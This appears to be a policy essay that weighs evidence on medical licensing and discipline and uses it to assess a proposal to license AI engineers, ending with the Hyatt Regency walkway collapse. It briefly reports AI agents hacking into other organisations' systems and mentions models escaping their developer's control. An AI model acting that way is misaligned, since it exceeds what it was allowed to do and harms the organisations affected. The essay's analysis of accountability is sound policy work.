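The board also needs a record of what the doctor knew and did. The surgeon's notes, the nurses' temperature charts and the laboratory results would show when the fever began and how the surgeon responded. The board's staff can subpoena these documents. Doctors must keep adequate records, and a board can discipline them for failing to, even if the treatment was good.

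For a complaint to lead to a sanction, a named doctor must be responsible. The patient's notes would normally identify the surgeon who decided to wait, and the board has power over that surgeon through their licence. If the infection spread because the hospital had too few nurses, the board could do little, since it licenses doctors, not hospitals.

Other doctors must be able to judge the doctor's decision. A surgeon who treats similar patients can say whether most colleagues would have acted sooner, because surgeons share training and have seen many infections. Boards constantly have to find such reviewers. California's board advertises in its newsletter, highlights the specialties it needs most and sends staff to medical conferences to recruit.

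Finally, the board needs money and investigators. Enforcement cost California's board about $59.5 million in 2024-25, or roughly $380 for each licensed doctor. Keystone Law, a British law firm, says the GMC spends more than £56 million a year on fitness to practise, about a third of its budget.

Even California's board does not have the budget to keep up with its work. In July 2026 its complaint unit had 8,113 complaints pending, 72% more than a year earlier, and four unfilled posts. Investigators in the board's own office had about 35 cases each, and five of the jobs monitoring doctors on probation were vacant.

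## Whether medical licensing and discipline change conduct

Medical licensing could protect patients in three ways. It keeps untrained people from practising, it removes doctors who do harm, and the fear of losing a licence may make the remaining doctors behave better. The evidence is strongest for the first. AI safety pledges would depend mostly on the third, because the people who build frontier models are already highly skilled and the worry is that they will break their promises.

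### Keeping untrained people out

Doctors pushed for the early licensing laws partly to get rid of competitors, but at least some of those laws saved lives. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) studied American midwives between 1900 and 1940, when 22 states began to require them to be licensed. The researchers had death records from before and after the change for 18 of these states. They compared the change in maternal deaths when a state passed its law with the change over the same years in states that did not. This allowed for lasting differences between states and for medical advances that reached the whole country.

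Requiring midwives to have a licence cut maternal deaths by about 7 to 8%. Roughly 650 women died for every 100,000 live births in this period, so the laws prevented about 50 of those deaths. Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World War. If the laws affected only those births, deaths among midwives' patients fell by about 18%.

Several checks support the result. Deaths had not already begun to fall in the year before a law took effect. If doctors and midwives everywhere were getting better at preventing infection, deaths from tetanus and from infections unrelated to childbirth should have fallen too, but Anderson and colleagues found no sign that they did. An estimate based on records from 539 cities and towns was similar, a drop of 6.7%, but less certain.

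It is less clear which requirements mattered. California's midwives had to graduate from a recognised school and pass an examination, while Mississippi judged applicants only on qualities such as character, cleanliness and intelligence. Midwives' training often stressed how to recognise a dangerous birth and when to call a doctor.

Licensing had an unusually good chance of working with these midwives because most had never been regulated and some simple precautions, such as clean hands, were known to prevent deaths. AI developers have fewer proven precautions that an examiner could test.

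The evidence on licensing doctors is weaker. Anderson and colleagues cite a study that linked stricter requirements for doctors to fewer deaths from childbirth and appendicitis in the early twentieth century, but it used only two years of data for childbirth and three for appendicitis.

Where a profession already has licences, making the rules stricter seems to achieve less. In another study that Anderson and colleagues review, US Air Force recruits from the states with the strictest rules for dentists had no healthier teeth than recruits from elsewhere, though there was evidence that strict rules made basic dental care more expensive. States that stopped nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) from prescribing controlled drugs had higher prices for children's routine check-ups and no fewer infant deaths. Regulating child care reduced the number of centres but improved care in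 those that remained.

### Removing dangerous doctors

Revoking a doctor's license should protect patients when the board chooses the right doctor, but boards miss many of the doctors most likely to warrant it. Oshel and Steinbrook report that 9,837 American doctors had at least five malpractice payments on record by the end of 2023, a worse history than well over 99% of doctors. Boards had never taken any action against 75% of them.

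Malpractice payments are an unreliable measure of competence, but hospitals' decisions are harder to dismiss. Hospitals and similar organisations had restricted 17,054 doctors' right to practise on their premises for more than 30 days. Boards had acted against only 51.8% of these doctors, even counting reprimands, and against 54.1% of the 933 doctors whose peers had judged them an immediate threat to health or safety.

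Some medical boards barely look for reports about their doctors. The National Practitioner Data Bank will alert a board within 24 hours of any new report about one of its doctors, for $2.50 per doctor a year. In 2023, 32 boards had not signed up any doctors for these alerts.

Even when a medical board acts, it can be too slow to prevent harm. Washington State's board waited six weeks to announce charges against a doctor whom patients had repeatedly accused of sexual misconduct, according to *Washington Law Says to Alert the Public When Doctors Are Accused* (Hiruko, 2026). He kept seeing patients, and one alleges that he abused her during those weeks. In Arizona, a report found that the medical board's delays in handling complaints were putting patients at risk (Fischer, 2026, *Arizona Medical Board's slow response endangers patients*). Pendo, McIntosh and colleagues, in *Protecting Patients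 from Physicians Who Inflict Harm*, say it is unclear why boards sometimes fail to remove seriously offending doctors promptly after they are reported.

Most disciplined doctors keep their licences or can try to regain them, so it matters whether they offend again. Grant and Alfred found in 2007 that about 20% of doctors who received severe sanctions were repeat offenders. They also found that boards imposed very different penalties for similar violations, and they recommended revoking the licences of doctors who were repeatedly penalised, according to California Healthline's *Doctors and Nurses*.

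The 20% figure does not measure how well sanctions work. Boards may watch disciplined doctors more closely and so catch more of their later offences, while other offences never come to light. The figure also lacks a comparison group of similar doctors whom the boards did not discipline. *Addressing Recidivism*, published in the regulators' own journal, described data on repeat offending as sparse. *Why Quantifying Recidivism After Remediation Is So Difficult*, from a company that runs remedial courses, gave many reasons why it is hard to track the company's former students. Washington's board reviewed its sanctions from 2008 to 2020 and found common patterns in the timing of repeat offences, which it thought might help boards step in earlier (*An Evaluation of Clinicians with Subsequent Disciplinary Actions*, 2022).

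A new California law will stop some doctors with a history of sexual misconduct towards patients from getting their licences back, according to *Team 10 investigation prompts new California law* (Grabish, 2026).

### Deterring everyone else

If the threat of discipline improves conduct, doctors should behave better in states with strict boards. Discipline rates differ enough between states to make the comparison worthwhile. Harris and Byhoff (2017), in *Variations by state in physician disciplinary actions by US medical licensure boards*, analysed 21,647 disciplinary actions from 2010 to 2014. Boards took 3.75 actions a year per 1,000 doctors, 1.15 of them serious, according to Becker's Spine's *5 things to know about variation in physician discipline across state lines*. Delaware's rate was four times that of Massachusetts.

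In the latest ranking by the consumer group Public Citizen, published in November 2026, Alaska, Ohio and Alabama had the highest rates of serious discipline of doctors from 2023 to 2025, and Indiana had the lowest. Georgia was next to last, averaging 13.3 serious actions a year among about 55,000 doctors, according to *Georgia medical board among weakest in nation* (Teegardin, 2026).

These figures measure punishment, though, and neither Public Citizen nor Harris and Byhoff tested whether patients in the stricter states received better care. A low rate of discipline could mean that a board ignores misconduct, or that doctors fear the board so much that they rarely give it a reason to act.

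The rankings also change too much to be a reliable guide to how strict a board is. Delaware was among the three highest states in Harris and Byhoff's study and New York among the lowest (Michigan Medicine's *For Doctors Behaving Badly, Punishments Vary by State*). In Public Citizen's ranking for 2021 to 2023, New York came 12th of 54 boards and Delaware 51st. The rankings differ partly because Harris and Byhoff's included minor penalties. A few cases can also move a small state a long way. Alaska was 15th in 2021–23 with five serious actions a year, so it needed only a few more to reach the top. A doctor in such a state could hardly have known how strict the board was, let alone adjusted to it.

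A crackdown on sick notes in Chile provides better evidence of deterrence. In September 2021 the authority that oversees sick leave for publicly insured workers audited doctors who issued unusually large numbers of notes. It sanctioned 188 who could not justify them, suspending their access to the electronic system for issuing notes. *The Effects of Intervening the Supply Side of Fraudulent Sick Leaves Market* (Celhay, Figueroa and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects of the crackdown using data on about 22 million notes. The researchers could follow 176 of the sanctioned doctors, who had issued an average of 2,719 notes each before the crackdown, compared with 116 for other doctors.

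The sanctioned doctors' output of notes fell by about 40% relative to similar doctors who had escaped punishment. Some of that fall must have come from the suspensions, so it does not prove that the doctors became more honest. The similar doctors are more informative because they were not suspended. They issued 9 to 14% fewer notes after the crackdown, even though some of the sanctioned doctors' patients went looking for a new supplier. Celhay and colleagues found no consistent change among the remaining doctors, which makes it less likely that a nationwide event caused the drop.

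American doctors seem to react similarly when the government punishes a colleague for fraud. Chen, Shin and Jena (2019), in *Physician Deterrence from Fraud and Other Health Crimes*, studied organisations in which the federal government had barred a doctor from Medicare and Medicaid, the two big public health insurance programmes. They used a statistical model to identify colleagues who were likely to be committing fraud too. Those colleagues billed Medicare less after prosecutors indicted the first doctor, and the effect was greatest in large organisations.

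Punishment does not always have this effect. Mathur found that disciplinary action connected with the arrest of doctors over opioids reduced the number of opioid pills prescribed by about 20%, and that the reduction grew over time after an arrest. But the average effect was zero in counties where the arrests came after 2010. Some of the earlier reduction may also have come from the loss of the arrested doctors' own prescriptions.

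In all three cases the authorities tracked things they could count, such as sick notes, bills or pills, and used computer records to find the doctors with the highest totals without waiting for a complaint. Other doctors with high totals could easily see that they might be next. A pledge to run a named safety test would suit this kind of enforcement. But none of these studies isolates the effect of a licensing board. The Chilean sanctions came from a sick-leave authority, and the American ones involved criminal charges or the loss of public insurance money.

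Little evidence suggests that boards have achieved anything similar for misconduct in general. In *Toward More Effective Self-Regulation in Medicine*, McAneny and Crigger reviewed eight years of cases before the AMA's disciplinary council, most of which began with a state board's action. The types of violation had hardly changed since an earlier review covering 2004 to 2008. They concluded that discipline after the fact is not enough and that medical schools should identify likely offenders earlier. However, these records cover only doctors whom boards caught, so they cannot measure how many others the threat of discipline deterred.

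### Why it is hard to isolate the board's effect

It is hard to tell whether discipline by a medical board changes doctors' conduct, because other penalties often apply to the same case. If a surgeon performs unnecessary operations, an injured patient may sue, the hospital may stop the surgeon from operating there, and the malpractice insurer may refuse to renew the policy. Medicare may stop paying, and prosecutors may bring charges. The board may then suspend the surgeon's licence. If colleagues become more careful, any of these actions could be the reason. The board often learns about a case from a hospital, an insurer or a court, so the other penalties may already have influenced colleagues before it acts.

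Comparing states does not solve this problem, because a state with a strict board may also have more lawsuits or better reporting by hospitals. Modern medicine poses another difficulty, according to Anderson and colleagues, because a patient's health usually depends on several specialists. Their study of early midwives was so informative because one person was usually responsible for a home birth.

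Georgia could provide a better test. The state spends a significant part of doctors' licence fees on other things, and its medical board plans to ask legislators for 25 new posts to clear its backlog. If it gets them, researchers could compare the change in patients' outcomes there with the change in states whose boards stayed the same size. They could not rely on the number of disciplinary cases, because more investigators would find more misconduct even if doctors were behaving better.

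### The deterrence calculation

Without good direct evidence, we can at least estimate how large the threat is. A doctor who cares only about money will avoid a breach if p × L > G, where p is the chance of being caught and punished, L is the loss from the punishment and G is the gain from the breach. The following example uses real disciplinary rates from 2021 to 2023, but the other figures are assumptions:

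- The doctor earns $300,000 a year and could earn $100,000 in other work.
- The doctor has 15 years left until retirement, so losing the licence costs 15 × $200,000, or $3 million. This ignores the fact that money is worth more now than later.
- In any year, 5% of doctors are committing serious breaches. This borrows an old estimate, cited by Sawicki, of the share of American doctors who are incompetent and unscrupulous.
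- Boards take serious action only against doctors in this group, and each action ends a career.

Boards took 0.81 serious actions a year per 1,000 licences. Most doctors have done nothing to deserve punishment, so p should be calculated for offenders alone. Under these assumptions, 50 of every 1,000 doctors are offenders, so an offender's chance of punishment is 0.81 ÷ 50, or about 1.6% a year. Multiplying this by $3 million gives an expected loss of $48,600.

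| Board | Serious actions per 1,000 licences a year | An offender's yearly chance of punishment | Expected loss per year of offending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 1.82 | 3.6% | $109,200 |
| US average | 0.81 | 1.6% | $48,600 |
| Indiana | 0.17 | 0.3% | $10,200 |

If the doctor could earn an extra $60,000 a year from unnecessary procedures, the threat of discipline would be enough to deter them in Ohio, but not in Indiana or in a state with an average board.

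The result depends heavily on the number of offenders, which nobody knows. If only 1% of doctors were committing serious breaches, each offender's risk would be five times higher, and the average board would deter any breach worth less than $243,000 a year. But many serious actions are suspensions or restrictions that cost a doctor much less income than the loss of a career. Delay also weakens deterrence, because a doctor who keeps practising for three years while a case is pending can collect the extra $60,000 each year.

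Real doctors do not know these odds. A doctor who has just read that a colleague lost their licence may overestimate the odds, which is one reason for boards to publicise their decisions. Conscience, reputation and fear of lawsuits also restrain doctors, so boards may need to provide only part of the deterrent.

The same formula suggests that an AI licensing board would need to catch a far larger share of offenders than medical boards do. An engineer might also have $3 million to lose, but stand to gain $1 million in share value by releasing a model without a promised test. The board would deter this engineer only if the chance of losing the licence were above one in three, about 20 times an offending doctor's yearly risk from an average board. If the engineer could easily find other well-paid software work, the chance would have to be higher still.

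### Whether licensing mainly protects doctors

Critics argue that licensing benefits licence holders more than the public. By limiting who may do the work, it reduces competition and raises prices, and people who cannot afford a licensed professional may turn to something worse. Hall and Horwitz argue in *Midwifery Licensing* that today's state laws against independent practice by midwives increase costs, reduce access to care and may even make women and infants less safe. This is compatible with the findings about the early twentieth century, since modern rules can restrict midwives who are already well trained.

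The critics also say that doctors are too lenient with other doctors. Doctors hold 13 of the 15 seats on Georgia's board. Allensworth, a law professor, identified 1,790 state licensing boards across all professions and found that doctors dominate nearly all the medical ones. In *Doctors Playing Lawyers*, Allensworth and Gallagher (2024) compared disciplinary cases from one American state with British ones and judged the British outcomes "more appropriately harsh". The British system relies more on legal expertise, written guidance and people from outside the profession. How harsh penalties should be is a matter of opinion, but the comparison suggests that a country can license doctors without leaving their discipline so completely to other doctors.

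Leniency is difficult to distinguish from a lack of resources. Georgia's board cannot keep up with its complaints or with overseeing doctors who have had several malpractice payouts, and legislators largely ignored a state audit that recommended better funding (Teegardin, Robbins and Quinton, 2026, *Underfunded Georgia medical board does little to stop doctors*). A board made up entirely of patients would struggle with the same budget. The evidence on leniency is also mixed. *Prescribing Justice* (Heumann, Pinaire and Lerman, 2007) examined New Jersey doctors with felony convictions. The disciplinary records suggested that the board had been harsh, but the lawyers interviewed for the study described it as lenient.

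The main reply to the critics is that patients cannot judge medical quality for themselves. In the early twentieth century, many women who could afford a doctor to deliver their babies chose one over a midwife, because people widely believed doctors were more competent. Yet studies from the time found that mothers attended by doctors died at higher rates than those attended by trained midwives. Doctors used forceps too often and carried infections from their other patients. If women could not tell which kind of attendant was safer, they would have found it even harder to identify a careless individual.

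*The American Medical Association*, a 1954 study in the *Yale Law Journal*, credited the association with raising the quality of medical education and care, but warned that the public's limited knowledge of medicine made the association's power over the profession more dangerous. Patients who can't judge a doctor's competence will also struggle to tell whether a rule is meant to protect them or doctors' incomes.

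Some economists would rather give patients better information and let them choose. Massachusetts, for example, lets people look up the malpractice payments a doctor has made in the past ten years, but the American Medical Association has opposed opening the national data bank to the public. More choice does not always improve care. *The Effects of Competition on Physician Prescribing* (Currie, Li and Schnell, 2023) found that when states let nurse practitioners prescribe controlled drugs without a doctor's oversight, general practitioners faced more competition and prescribed more opioids.

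The evidence supports a basic standard of training for work that can kill people, but it gives much less support to adding further requirements or to leaving discipline mainly to members of the profession. Better public information is also a less promising alternative to licensing in AI than in medicine, because a patient who learns that a doctor is dangerous can switch doctors, while a dangerous AI model may harm even people who know about the danger and never use it.

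## The proposal to license AI engineers

Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, wants AI engineers to hold licences. She would copy most of medicine's system, including compulsory degrees and tribunals that can end a career, but hopes to avoid its failings, such as underfunded boards and rules that mainly keep out competitors.

Sharma's case starts with bad engineering rather than models that escape human control. In 2020 developers rushed out hundreds of AI tools to help hospitals cope with Covid-19, and some took no more than four weeks to build, test and deploy. Researchers later assessed 62 tools for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course and found none of them fit for clinical use. Sharma blames poor data, basic errors of method and the decision to sell half-finished products to desperate customers. She thinks engineers who could lose their careers over such work would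 be more careful.

She doubts that regulators or courts could solve the problem alone. Governments update rules slowly, cannot match the salaries that AI companies pay, and often rely on those companies for advice. Victims who sue must show a concrete injury and prove what caused it, which is difficult when nobody fully understands how the system works. Engineers know the technology best, and they make the early decisions that are hard to undo.

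### What the system would look like

Future engineers would take AI degrees at accredited universities. Many universities already offer such degrees, but very few require courses in safety, security or ethics. Sharma would make these courses compulsory.

A federal licensing board would then decide who may practise. Her earlier essay, *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023), described a board of AI engineers and left open whether Congress or the states should create it. She now prefers a single national board because AI products cross state lines, and she wants it to include members of the public. Congress could give people who do not practise AI engineering as many seats as those who do.

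The board and the professional associations would write technical and ethical standards that every licence holder had to follow. Sharma would model these standards on the manual American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years reviewing research for it, testing draft criteria in the field and responding to public criticism. She finds existing AI standards, including the ACM's code of ethics, threadbare by comparison.

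Colleagues and members of the public could report an engineer who broke the standards, for example by failing to check training data for privacy violations. Professional tribunals would investigate and could impose penalties ranging from compulsory training to loss of the engineer's license.

People harmed by an AI product could also sue the engineer for malpractice, even if they had never bought or used it, and no contract could waive that right. Sharma expects employers to pay for engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors. Bryan Choi, a law professor who studies software safety, points out in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) that no such insurance exists yet, so insurers would have to experiment with prices.

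For safety pledges, the tribunals matter more than the lawsuits. Choi explains that a driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone may get a ticket but has not committed negligence, because negligence requires an injury. Similarly, if an engineer released a model without a promised safety test and the model did no harm, nobody could sue the engineer, but a tribunal could still punish them.

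### Guarding against protectionism

Sharma accepts that some professions use licensing to protect themselves, and that medical boards enforce their standards too weakly. She would fund the AI board generously and open its proceedings to the public. If engineers still wouldn't discipline each other, Congress could give enforcement powers to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Accounting already has an outside enforcer, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The FTC could also bring antitrust cases against a licensing board that shut out competitors.

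She wants Congress to leave the standard of care out of the statute. State legislatures wrote some medical guidelines into law, and patients then could not challenge those guidelines in court even after they had gone out of date.

One of Sharma's own objections to regulation also applies to these safeguards. If the government cannot afford AI experts, it will struggle to staff a board or an FTC unit that can judge engineers' work. A medical board can draw its reviewers from a large profession, but only a handful of organisations can train the most advanced AI models, so most qualified reviewers would work for the accused engineer's employer or one of its rivals. The board could turn to academics and retired engineers, but their knowledge might quickly go out of date.

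### Incompetence and broken promises

Much of the proposal deals with engineers who do not know how to build a safe system. That focus was reasonable for the Covid tools, but a degree course or an entrance exam would do little to stop a skilled engineer at a frontier developer from skipping a test the company had promised to run.

Sharma's article discussed rogue AI only as a long-term possibility. After OpenAI's agents hacked into other organisations' systems, she told Gosier in October 2026 that she "did not really expect it to be this soon". She still recommended licensing, mainly because a profession gives its members "loyalty to something outside of your employer or yourself". Such loyalty addresses broken promises better than an examination would, but in the experiments on oaths, general appeals to honour and trust had little effect by themselves.

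Loyalty of this kind also develops slowly. Sharma told Gosier that professionalisation was "not a quick fix, like passing a law that AI engineers need licenses". Engineers from different companies would first need to meet freely, share information and learn from each other. This process took decades in medicine. Sharma gave no timetable for AI, though her article says it could take years.

Discipline could start before the rest of the licensing system is in place. Choi suggests admitting people already in the AI workforce through a "diploma privilege", which would license them without a new examination. This would be a poor check on their competence, but it would put them under the board's authority from the first day. If the aim is to enforce safety pledges, that authority is more urgent than the examination.

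### Who would need a licence

Sharma distinguishes the practice of AI engineering from the science of it. People who build AI products for the public would need a licence. Academic researchers and open-source communities would not, just as a scientist who studies new treatments in a laboratory is not practising medicine. Training a commercial model would count as practice. The board would decide whether compiling the training data or testing the model counted too, and could revise its decision as the field developed.

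A law meant to back safety pledges would have to settle whether testing requires a licence. Many of those pledges are promises to test, and a company could escape them by giving the work to people the board doesn't regulate. The engineer who certifies the test results should therefore need a licence, but assistants could run the tests without one if that engineer is responsible for their work.

Data work needs a similar division. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) describes much of it as rote work that companies often outsource. But people exercise most of their control over a model before training, when they choose the data and settings, because the learning process then configures the model automatically. Licensing everyone who labels images would burden many people who make no important decisions. It would be enough to license the person who approves the final dataset, who could, for example,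 insist on removing instructions for making a pathogen. This would also make it harder for companies to avoid responsibility by using contractors, a risk that Choi raises.

Most academic research could safely stay exempt, since few universities can afford to train a frontier model. Exempting research inside AI companies would be riskier, because a model can escape its developer's control before it is sold. A licence that covered only commercial products might therefore apply too late. The law could instead cover any project above a certain size, whatever its purpose, perhaps using the computing threshold in California's SB 53.

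Sharma dislikes such thresholds. She argues that no widely available model reached the American and European thresholds when governments adopted them, though many models were already causing harm. This objection matters less for a licence aimed only at the most dangerous models. She also argues that developers will learn to get the same abilities from less computation. The board would therefore need the power to lower the threshold.

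The exemption for open-source work is the hardest to defend, because a company cannot recall a model once it has published the weights. Sharma herself imagines the profession deciding that publishing highly capable models is against the public interest, in which case Meta could not make its engineers publish them. But the board could discipline those engineers only if they needed a licence. A better rule would exempt volunteers who share small models and tools but require a licence to approve the release of any model above the threshold.

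The resulting licence would be narrower than Sharma's in most respects. It would not have covered the Covid tools, but it would cover company research and open releases that hers might not.

Licensing AI engineers is also difficult because AI does some of their work. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that professional licences exist to certify scarce human judgement, and that nobody knows what they certify once an AI system has produced the work. The paper is about professions in general, but its argument clearly applies to AI engineers who use AI to write code or run tests. It suggests, among other things, a licence that makes the holder strictly liable for any AI output they sign. That would suit a safety-test report, because the engineer could not blame the software for a false result. But if there were too many tests for a person to check, careful engineers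 might refuse to sign, leaving the job to careless ones.

### Code as speech

American opponents of licensing could also object that the First Amendment protects code as a form of speech. Programmers write code for other people to read as well as for computers to run, and researchers publish it to explain their ideas. On this view, requiring a licence to publish code is like requiring one to publish a newspaper. *Dent v. West Virginia* doesn't answer the objection, because it concerned due process, not speech.

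The objection is strongest against requiring a licence to publish research or source code, and weaker against requiring one to run a commercial AI service, which does things for customers as well as expressing ideas. Model weights are a difficult case because they are long lists of numbers that hardly anyone reads but can make a computer do dangerous things.

Sharma's exemptions for research and open-source work would avoid much of this conflict. Extending the licence to open releases would make people safer but also make the law easier to challenge. A rule against falsely certifying a safety test should be easier to defend in court, because it punishes deception and leaves engineers free to publish what they like.

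### Whether AI engineering has enough agreed practice

A licensing board needs some idea of what good work is. Critics say that AI engineering is an art without settled standards. Sharma replies that medicine is partly an art too, and that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work. She says a profession starts with crude rules against the worst practices and refines them over time. In AI, such rules could already draw on basic statistics, tests for bias, and red-teaming.

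Medicine's history partly supports her, since states licensed doctors before medicine was very effective. But a board created before its field has good standards may enforce bad ones, as the medical societies did when they banned doctors from consulting homeopaths.

Sharma also presents Choi as a sceptic who thinks AI is too young and too short of agreed standards for a professional standard of care. Choi argues almost the reverse, that the standard used for doctors, called customary care, exists precisely for fields where experts disagree. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and can find a whole industry careless. In a malpractice case against a doctor, it asks only whether the doctor followed an accepted practice, even one that most doctors reject. Without the customary care test, juries might blame doctors for deaths that even good doctors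 cannot prevent.

Choi would apply customary care only when three conditions hold: the work depends on uncertain judgement, even competent work often turns out badly, and society cannot do without the service. AI met the second condition easily. It met the first less clearly, because engineers choose many settings by trial and error but mostly stay close to what has worked before. Their methods might therefore converge, which would let juries apply ordinary reasonable care instead.

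The third condition was the main obstacle in 2024, when Choi did not consider AI an essential service. Choi compared AI to early air travel, which American law treated as so hazardous that operators had to pay for crash damage no matter how careful they had been. Choi recommended this rule, called strict liability, for AI in the near term. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars recommend new work, agreed.

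But in an essay published that September, Choi wrote that customary care was "arguably" a better fit for AI because practices were changing so fast. AI is also much more widely used now, which weakens the comparison with early aviation.

The choice of legal standard could decide a case in which an engineer releases a model without running a certain safety test, no other company runs that test either, and the model injures people.

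| Test | What the court asks | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasonable care | Would a reasonably careful engineer have run the test? | Liable if the jury thinks the whole industry was careless |
| Customary care | Did the engineer follow an accepted practice in the field? | Not liable, unless the omission was obviously unacceptable |
| Strict liability | Did the model cause the injury? | Liable, however careful the engineer was |

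Sharma favours customary care, partly because it would protect conscientious engineers from juries who do not understand their work. But it would be a weak way to enforce safety pledges. After four leading developers weakened or dropped their promises to pause, an engineer who continued development could have argued that not pausing was now customary. Because so few companies work at the frontier, the engineers most likely to be sued would largely set the standard by which courts judged them. Written standards could demand more than usual practice, but only if the profession was willing to adopt them over its employers' objections.

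Choi also thinks it would be odd to defer to a profession whose own leaders do not trust it to govern itself. Several of them have warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence and have called for outside control.

A tribunal could punish an engineer who falsely certified a promised test without settling these questions, because the company's promise would serve as the rule. But the tribunal could do nothing about a company that had promised too little.

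It is also uncertain whether a licence would change how courts treat engineers. According to The Texas Lawbook, American courts have almost always refused to hold software engineers to the professional standards that apply to doctors and lawyers. Sharma believes courts will keep refusing unless there is a formal licensing system. Choi thinks a licence is neither necessary nor sufficient, and notes that courts developed malpractice law for doctors when medical education was still poor.

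### When Texas licensed software engineers

Texas has already tried licensing people who write software. In June 1998 its engineering board recognised software engineering as a distinct branch of engineering, with its own route to a licence. John Speed, the board's former executive director, described the rules in *What Do You Mean I Can’t Call Myself a Software Engineer?* (Speed, 1999).

Software engineering had no examination yet, so the board accepted only very experienced applicants. They needed a suitable degree, at least 16 years of engineering experience (12 with an accredited engineering degree) and references from nine people, five of them licensed engineers.

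The board sought to regulate only some programming. It counted software that controlled machines, electrical devices or power systems as engineering, because writing it required knowledge of the equipment. It did not count most business and financial software, even if a fault could cost people a great deal of money. Programmers could write such software without a licence, but they broke the law if they offered that work to the public as "software engineering".

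The Texas board asked the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society to help define what an exam should cover. The ACM's council opposed licensing in May 1999, calling it premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. In June 2000 the ACM withdrew from the committee it ran with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too focused on licensing.

The ACM (2002) gave two main reasons for opposing the licensing of software engineers. They could get a licence only as "professional engineers", a category that covers all branches of engineering, so they would have to pass tests on subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. The public would also take a licence as an assurance that its holder could produce reliable software, and the ACM thought the field too immature to give that assurance. The second reason applies at least as strongly to AI, because a licence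 that appeared to guarantee safe models could make people trust them too much.

Two professors at Rice University in Houston had feared that the scheme would force universities to teach a rigid curriculum and prevent leading researchers from advising companies. After four years, however, their paper *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* reported that licensing had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". No student had asked them about it, and graduates working at Texas software companies told them it was basically invisible there. The only change at Rice was that the "software engineering" course had been renamed "software construction".

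NCEES, a national council, first offered a software engineering licensing examination in 2013. The Texas board had developed it with engineering associations including IEEE-USA and the IEEE Computer Society, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). Only 81 people took it in its first five sittings, and 19 registered for the April 2018 sitting. NCEES discontinued it after April 2019.

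The ACM had been right to worry about irrelevant subjects. Candidates first had to pass a general engineering examination, and IEEE-USA InSight notes that many competent software engineers lacked the background for it. An AI licence with its own examination would avoid this problem.

The bigger problem was that most software engineers did not need a licence. The Texas Occupations Code's *Employee of Private Corporation or Business Entity* (2019) exempts a company's full-time employees from the state's engineering licensing law when they only research, develop or design its products, which expressly include software. Speed called those who could use this industrial exemption the largest class of engineers in the country. Their main obligation was to avoid calling themselves engineers outside the company, which Speed called "title abstinence".

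Some firms may have applied the exemption even more broadly. In 2014 somebody asked the Texas Board of Professional Engineers for a formal opinion on it, complaining that many people in South Texas thought it also covered outside consultants who worked for industrial clients (*EAOR #34, Policy Advisory Request Regarding the Industry Exemption*).

Experience in Britain was similar. By 1999, software engineers there had been able to become chartered engineers for about a decade, and could lose that status for misconduct. But Trevor Burridge, a consultant who contributed to Speed's article, reported that only a small minority applied for any form of professional membership. Employers seldom asked for chartered status, and it brought no extra pay.

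Because so few engineers held licences, the Texas scheme provides little evidence on whether engineers behave better when they could lose one. It does suggest that engineers will not get a licence unless the law or their employers require one. Medicine has no comparable exemption, so even a surgeon employed full-time by a hospital needs a licence. If Congress copied the Texas rule into a law on AI, independent consultants would need licences, but the full-time engineers who build models for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic would not.

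## Who would answer for a failure at an AI company

Even if a law on AI engineers covered company employees, a licensing board would still have to work out which employee was responsible for a failure. That could be harder than in medicine, where a patient's notes usually identify the surgeon who made a decision. Hundreds of people may work on a frontier model, each building a small part of it or approving one step. This is a difficulty for Sharma's view that the individual engineer is the most effective pressure point in AI development.

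### When AI writes the code

AI also now writes much of the code at Anthropic and Google. After applying to sell shares to the public in October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. It also disclosed that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the filing that gives both figures. Google put its share of AI-written code at 75%, up from 25% in October 2024, according to TechSpot.

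People cannot check that much code closely. An engineer who wrote 100 lines of code a day in 2024 and now contributes 4,500 would have to read more than nine lines a minute, all day, to review it all. One Anthropic engineer had not written any code for five months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development tasks, according to iProfesional's *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic* (2026). A licensing board looking for the person who made a bad decision might find only someone who had accepted Claude's suggestion. Because an AI system has no licence to revoke, the board would have to hold a person responsible for work they did not do and may not have read.

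### The engineer's seal

Structural engineers also divide their work among many people, but the law makes clear who answers for the result. A licensed engineer puts a personal seal on the plans and takes responsibility for them, including the parts that other people drew. Under the Missouri law of the 1970s, an engineer who sealed any document for a project became responsible for all the engineering in it, unless they attached a signed statement excluding other documents.

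The best-known test of that law followed the collapse of two walkways into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City on 17 July 1981, which killed 114 people and injured at least 186. In the original design, the second-floor and fourth-floor walkways hung from the same steel rods, which ran down from the roof. The steel fabricator found this difficult to build and proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one with a second set of rods. This doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections.

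The connections were too weak even before the change. By one estimate, the original design could carry only 60% of the load that the building code required (Rechtien 2014, *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*). Hoke (2007), a lawyer for the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), puts the figure for the finished version at about 30%.

Several people could have found the fault, but each relied on somebody else. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, expected the fabricator to design the connections. The fabricator thought the engineers had already designed them, and gave the detailed drawings to a subcontractor, who did no calculations either. Duncan did not do the necessary calculations before telling the architects that the new arrangement was safe. Duncan's superior, Jack Gillum, sealed the structural drawings without checking that anyone had reviewed the crucial one. Gillum was responsible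 for about ten engineers, each with six or seven projects at a time.

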